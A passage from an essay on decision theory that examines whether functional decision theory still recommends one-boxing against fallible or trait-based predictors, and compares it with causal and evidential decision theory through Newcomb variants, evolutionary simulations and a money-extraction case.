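A predictor is less sensitive if it fills the box for every Scot whenever most Scots one-box. Suppose that 80 percent of Scots one-box, including the tenth who reason as Fiona does. If that tenth switched, 70 percent would still one-box and the box would still be full, so the functional gap is zero and she takes both boxes. If the figure were 55 percent, the switch would reduce it to 45 percent and empty the box, so she should one-box. If she doesn't know the figure and considers every possible split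 among the other nine-tenths equally likely, her tenth has a one-in-nine chance of deciding the majority, which is easily enough for her to one-box.

These figures assume that the fairy tale gave its readers a shared way of reasoning. If it taught them an argument for one-boxing, and Fiona relies on that argument, then supposing that it led her to a different conclusion gives her a reason to suppose that it led them to a different conclusion too. But if it only left them with a vague distaste for greed, it influences their choices in much the same way as a lesion would, and Fiona could imagine her reasoning coming out differently while theirs stayed the same. She is also unusual among Scots because she chooses by working through equation 4. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 of her compatriots reason in a way that would change with hers, she should take both boxes from the first of these predictors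 after all.

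## What fallible predictors do to the case for functional decision theory

Much of FDT's appeal comes from the idea that a rational agent should get the million dollars in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that agents who follow FDT often won't get it, because FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on a trait of the agent. If most predictors do, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

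Defenders of FDT could reply that a prediction based on a gene or a passport does depend on the agent's decision function. But FDT still lacks an account of what depends on what, and MacAskill considers the theory "a promissory note" until it has one. Its defenders could instead accept two-boxing in these cases, but they would then have to explain why someone who finds one-boxing compelling should care how the predictor works.

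### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

Demski accepts two-boxing. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the output of her decision function. A problem can be of both kinds, only one, or neither.

| | Prediction depends on her decision function | Prediction doesn't depend on it |
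|---|---|---|
| Her choice is evidence about the prediction | The usual Newcomb's problem | A gene she can't detect |
| Her choice is no further evidence | Two transparent boxes | Her nationality, if she knows the predictor uses it |

Yudkowsky and Soares already recommend one-boxing with transparent boxes, so they were never simply following the evidence. Demski thinks it reasonable to expect opposite cases, in which FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing even though the evidence favours it.

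This answers the charge of inconsistency but narrows the motivation for FDT, because to prefer FDT, someone has to care about why one-boxers get rich. Someone who one-boxes only because she has heard that one-boxers get rich has the same reason to one-box when the predictor reads genes.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if two methods always make the same predictions, an agent's choice shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used. FDT violates this principle. He imagines a gene that matches people's choices 99.9 percent of the time, and a simulation that is wrong about exactly the same people. The opaque box holds $3,000 or nothing, and the other box holds $1,000. FDT recommends two-boxing if the predictor uses the gene and one-boxing if it uses the simulation. To support the principle, he imagines that both methods send a signal and that the first to arrive determines what goes into the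 opaque box. It seems absurd to care which signal arrives first when both carry the same prediction.

Fiona can answer that the messages match only because she chooses as she does. If her decision function had returned a different output, the simulation's result would have changed but her gene would have stayed the same, so the order of arrival would have mattered.

The principle is also a problem for CDT, which Bentham's Bulldog considers probably correct. Suppose an attendant fills the box after watching the agent choose, while a predictor filled an identical box yesterday, and the two always agree. Carl one-boxes if offered the attendant's box and two-boxes if offered the predictor's. Bentham's Bulldog could say that the attendant isn't predicting anything, but he would still need to explain why a causal connection, but not a functional one, can justify treating matching results differently.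 Eve is the only one of the three who ignores the difference in both examples.

### Why one-boxers are rich

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory (FDT) largely on the basis of its results. They say that "FDT agents get more of what they want out of life", and that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. Their argument is related to one-boxers' old taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

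The simplest version of this argument fails when the predictor relies on a hidden trait. Suppose again that the predictor reads a one-boxing gene that half of all players have, and that 80 percent of people act in line with their genes. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, the same as against an equally accurate acquaintance who models their reasoning. If average winnings alone determined which choice was rational, one-boxing would be rational in both cases, and FDT would be wrong to recommend two-boxing in the gene case.

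The example of the daughter doesn't help here, because asking which news would please a parent is how Eve, who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), evaluates a choice. A parent who learned only that her daughter had one-boxed against the gene-reading predictor should be delighted. Similarly, MacAskill says of a daughter who may carry a gene that causes cancer that he would hope to hear she followed EDT.

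An experiment could distinguish the two predictors. Suppose that after the players' genes are fixed, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether each player gets a decision function that one-boxes or one that two-boxes. Half of each group has the gene for one-boxing and finds the million, so the one-boxers average $500,000 and the two-boxers $501,000. But if the acquaintance looked at the players only after they had been given their decision functions, he would still predict 80 percent of each group correctly, and the one-boxers would still average more.

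A causal decision theorist would want a different experiment, in which the coin determines each player's physical act after the predictor has filled the boxes. Nobody has run these experiments, so the averages are only arithmetic from the assumed accuracy when half the boxes are full.

| What the experimenter does | Gene: one-boxers | Gene: two-boxers | Model: one-boxers | Model: two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
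| Only watches | $800,000 | $201,000 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Assigns decision functions before the predictor looks | $500,000 | $501,000 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Assigns acts after the predictor has finished | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Eve's advice fits the averages in the top row, Fiona's fits the middle row, and Carl's fits the bottom row. An argument from wealth can therefore support FDT if we count only the wealth that comes from having a particular decision function. That restriction gives supporters of FDT a principled reason to treat the two predictors differently, but supporters of CDT or EDT don't have to accept the restriction.

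The experiment also bears on a claim by Bentham's Bulldog that followers of EDT do best in the smoking lesion problem, since they smoke less and nonsmokers are healthier. That would be true if the lesion made people less likely to follow EDT. If people's decision theories are unrelated to their lesions, followers of EDT get cancer as often as everyone else and miss out on smoking. For the same reason, followers of EDT would average $500,000 against the gene-reading predictor if they all took one box, while followers of CDT and FDT would average $501,000. An Eve who knew this about the other Eves would no longer treat her choice as evidence about her gene, and she would take both boxes too.

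### A population of agents who read one another

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a case close to the middle row of the table. In its simplest game, a large population contains equal numbers of agents who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, agents who always cooperate, and agents who follow FDT. The defectors stand in for followers of CDT, who would defect whatever they knew about an opponent. Agents play in random pairs, and those who score well are more likely to reproduce. A small fraction of agents switch to a randomly chosen type, which has roughly the same effect as the experimenter's coin.

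Before each game, an agent receives a signal of her opponent's type that is right 90 percent of the time. If both cooperate, each scores 7. If both defect, each scores 4. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the cooperator scores 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own score by 3 points, and her opponent's cooperation always raises it by 6, so FDT recommends cooperating when the chance that the opponent's choice depends on hers is above 50 percent. In the first generation, a follower of FDT who receives the FDT signal has a 90 percent chance of facing another follower, who has a 90 percent chance of having received the correct signal about her. The chance that both are running the same function on the same signal is 81 percent, which is high enough for her to cooperate.

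The design favours FDT because an agent's signal depends on its decision rule and usually changes when the rule does. Topper argues that this is realistic because people partly reveal their intentions in their faces and manner, which is why poker players watch one another. But people also judge one another by fixed traits. Suppose each agent inherited a coloured badge along with its rule, and opponents saw only the badge. A mutant that began defecting but kept a trusted colour would receive as much cooperation as before and score 3 points more in every game. Selection would favour such mutants until the badge stopped predicting anything. FDT, like CDT, recommends defecting in that situation, so an evolutionary test with badges wouldn't distinguish the two theories.

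### Richer, but not necessarily more rational

Causal decision theorists can accept every figure in these comparisons and still reject the argument. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) explains that a causalist will accuse one-boxers of comparing the wrong groups. Among people who enter a room with a full opaque box, two-boxers leave richer, and the same is true among those who enter a room with an empty one. One-boxers usually get the rooms with full boxes, but on this view that has no bearing on what to do inside.

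Schwarz agrees that followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, at least if everyone is purely selfish. But he thinks decision theories should instead be judged across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, and that CDT generally does better on that test. In one of his examples, a man can pay a blackmailer $1 or let a ruinous secret come out. The blackmailer is extremely good at spotting people who won't pay, and seldom threatens them. FDT recommends refusing because a policy of refusing makes the threat unlikely. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding the threat isn't one of his options.

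As in Bomb, the two sides disagree about whether the rare case or the average should guide him.

In a reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski proposes a rule for choosing the comparison: anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into it, and should judge a theory by how its followers deal with that whole process. Under this rule, the blackmail problem begins when the blackmailer looks for victims, and most followers of FDT never hear from him, whereas Schwarz starts the problem when the threat arrives. The rule is sensible for designing experiments, but it doesn't show that someone who has already received the threat must reason as if she hadn't.

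MacAskill objects that judging by the initial odds would also make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski answers that the agent uses the initial odds to judge a whole policy, and the best policy is to order whichever sandwich she learns she prefers. Choosing a policy by the initial odds and choosing an act by the updated odds lead to different choices only when somebody has predicted how the agent would respond to the information, as in Bomb.

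Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that dilemma. This rules out a tyrant who tortures anyone caught following FDT. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box. Only functional dependence makes Newcomb's problem fair when the predictor models the agent and unfair when it reads her genes. So the definition of fairness under which FDT succeeds already assumes that functional dependence is the kind that matters. Demski concedes that the original paper should have defined fairness precisely, and thinks this can be done in game theory.

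Schwarz also describes a case in which functional dependence seems to hurt the agent. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so FDT recommends that he have children. His father is like a fallible copy of him who decided a generation earlier. A follower of CDT with the same father would remain childless and enjoy his life.

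Schwarz would deal with real situations that resemble blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma by changing what agents want. Someone with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission can refuse a blackmailer while following CDT, and someone who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. Such agents would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem almost never arises.

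### An offer that loses money

In Newcomb's problem, Carl can say that he made the best of a bad situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which he can't, because he could have walked away with all his money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows this. He can't randomize his choice in a way that she couldn't foresee. Whichever box he buys has a 25 percent chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than he paid.

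Eve sees this and keeps her money. Carl holds the contents fixed, as he does in Newcomb's problem. If the seller expected him to buy one box, she filled the other, and if she expected him to buy neither, she filled both. At least one box is therefore full, so Carl's probabilities for the two boxes must add up to at least 1, and he must give at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least

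$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times \$3-\$1=\$0.50$$

to him, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he updates on his own choice and agrees that he has probably bought an empty box.

The seller could still make a profit if she were right only 51 percent of the time instead of 75. If she put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3, Carl would still value one of them at least a cent above its price, and she would make about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are at least this predictable. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves had reportedly won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

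They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller tells Carl that for 20 cents she will not offer him the boxes on Tuesday. Carl knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He would lose nothing if he refused both offers, but on Monday he can't commit himself to refusing the boxes.

Causal decision theorists can reply that a buyer with an unpredictable coin could choose a box at random and make money, though a seller who saw him toss it could empty both boxes. They could also change how CDT handles uncertainty. A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, will refuse both boxes here and still take both in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but their discussion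 leaves this defense of two-boxing open.

They count Levinstein and Soares's FDT among the theories that refuse to buy, which is right if the seller models the buyer's reasoning. When Fiona imagines her decision function returning "buy the left box", she also imagines that the seller probably foresaw this and left that box empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't consider a seller who predicts from a hidden trait, and Fiona does no better than Carl against such a seller. Suppose a gene inclines people towards either the left box or the right one, and 75 percent of buyers follow their genes. The seller tests for the gene and fills only the box it doesn't favor. Fiona doesn't know which version of the gene she has and considers both equally likely. Her gene doesn't depend on what her function returns, so she values each box at 50 cents more than its price. If the gene sways her as it sways other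 people, she loses 25 cents on average.

| How the seller predicts | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| She models the buyer's reasoning | Buys | Declines | Declines |
| She tests for a gene the buyer can't detect | Buys | Declines | Buys |

Fiona can partly protect herself. Both boxes look equally good to her, so something other than her calculation has to decide between them, and a slight genetic preference could easily do it. If she noticed herself leaning left, she could infer that the left box was probably empty and buy the right one. She could also adopt a rule of always taking the left box in a tie. Her gene would then have no influence on her choice, the seller would be right about her only half the time, and she would gain 50 cents on average. A seller who learned of the rule and emptied the left box would be modelling her reasoning, and Fiona would refuse to buy. But if the gene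 predicts her choice 75 percent of the time even with these precautions, FDT still tells her to buy.

A suspicion that the seller might be modelling her isn't enough to save her either. Let *m* be the probability that the seller models her reasoning, and suppose that the seller otherwise uses the gene and is right 75 percent of the time with both methods. Fiona then values a box at

$$3\times(0.5-0.25m)-1=0.5-0.75m$$

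dollars, so she buys unless *m* is at least 2/3. In Newcomb's problem, about one chance in a thousand that the predictor has an accurate model of her is enough to make her one-box. There the possible gain is a thousand times what she gives up, whereas here the prize is only three times the price. FDT's claim to protect agents from being exploited therefore depends much more heavily on how the predictor works than its recommendation to one-box does.

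EDT declines in both rows of the table, but it loses money elsewhere. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner named John whose captors have tossed a coin and will free him if it landed heads or torture him if it landed tails. Twice, they show him a light that is green for heads and red for tails, and is right 90 percent of the time. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. They then erase his memory, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

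John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the light means he has a 90 percent chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, he may be looking at the second light after rigging it himself, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT tells him to pay even though the coin has already landed. But people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and Carl and Fiona would both keep the dollar.

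### Becoming a one-boxer without approving of one-boxing

One can accept that it is better to be a one-boxer without accepting FDT. MacAskill proposes global CDT, which evaluates everything, including acts, characters, rules and dispositions, by its causal effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best act may be to defect, while the best sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, because other people can often tell what sort of person one is. He sees no contradiction here, since one verdict is about acts and the other is about character. A utilitarian might likewise do the most good by becoming someone who keeps promises without calculating the consequences each time.

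On this view, the argument from wealth rests on a confusion between a standard and a method. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to ask which method would serve an agent best over her lifetime. MacAskill doubts that the best method is FDT, or any theory in its pure form. He says he mostly relies on rough heuristics himself, since working through all the possible acts and outcomes for a single decision would take him years.

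Before any prediction is made, global CDT and FDT recommend the same dispositions: one-boxing if the predictor is an acquaintance who models the agent, and two-boxing if the prediction comes from a genetic test. They disagree once the acquaintance has made his prediction and the agent has to choose. FDT recommends that she act on her one-boxing disposition. According to global CDT, the disposition was worth having, but acting on it now costs her $1,000.

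Demski thinks this separation is unstable. If Carl could choose a decision procedure before meeting a series of predictors that model people, he would often choose FDT on CDT's own criteria, whereas Fiona would keep the procedure she has. Demski counts it against a theory if its followers would choose to replace it. He holds that the best procedure should select the best policies, which should select the best acts. A causal decision theorist can reply that a theory may be true even when believing it makes people worse off. Demski's argument is also weaker when the predictor is trait-based, because Carl then gains nothing by switching to FDT.

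Demski adds that global CDT could also evaluate an algorithm's output on a particular input. If changing that output would change what a predictor running the same algorithm does, global CDT could rate FDT's output best, even in Bomb. MacAskill would presumably still deny that this makes the act right.

Commitment theory, proposed in July 2026, keeps almost all of FDT's advice but gives up the claim that the advice is always rational. Its inventor asks people to make a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. A hitchhiker who has made it pays the driver out of loyalty to her past self, even if she thinks that paying no longer benefits her. The inventor compares this to telling oneself at night to get up early and then doing it. In Bomb, the committed agent weeps and rages at the predictor for its mistake, but still takes the box with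 the bomb. The inventor doesn't think commitment theory is the final truth and considers FDT's supporters closer to it, but he hopes that people who find their conclusions absurd will find his easier to accept.

He prefers a single commitment to MacAskill's many separate judgements because people can't form a suitable disposition for every situation in advance. The great commitment is meant to cover predictors that the agent never imagined meeting. It also covers predictors that studied her before she made it, where its benefits are less obvious. If someone formed his opinion of her last year, a commitment she makes today can't have influenced him, yet it tells her to one-box if an earlier commitment would have influenced him. The inventor answers that practically nobody has had a predictor watching them closely enough beforehand for this to matter. That seems right about detailed simulations,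 but old friends and relatives may have held rough opinions of her for decades, and a rough opinion is enough to matter when a million dollars is at stake.

An agent who uses commitment theory still needs to know how the predictor works. When she faces someone who is similar but not identical to her, or who knows her only slightly, she has to work out how far a commitment would have changed what that person did. The theory's inventor acknowledges that it doesn't answer that question and needs an account of such suppositions from elsewhere.
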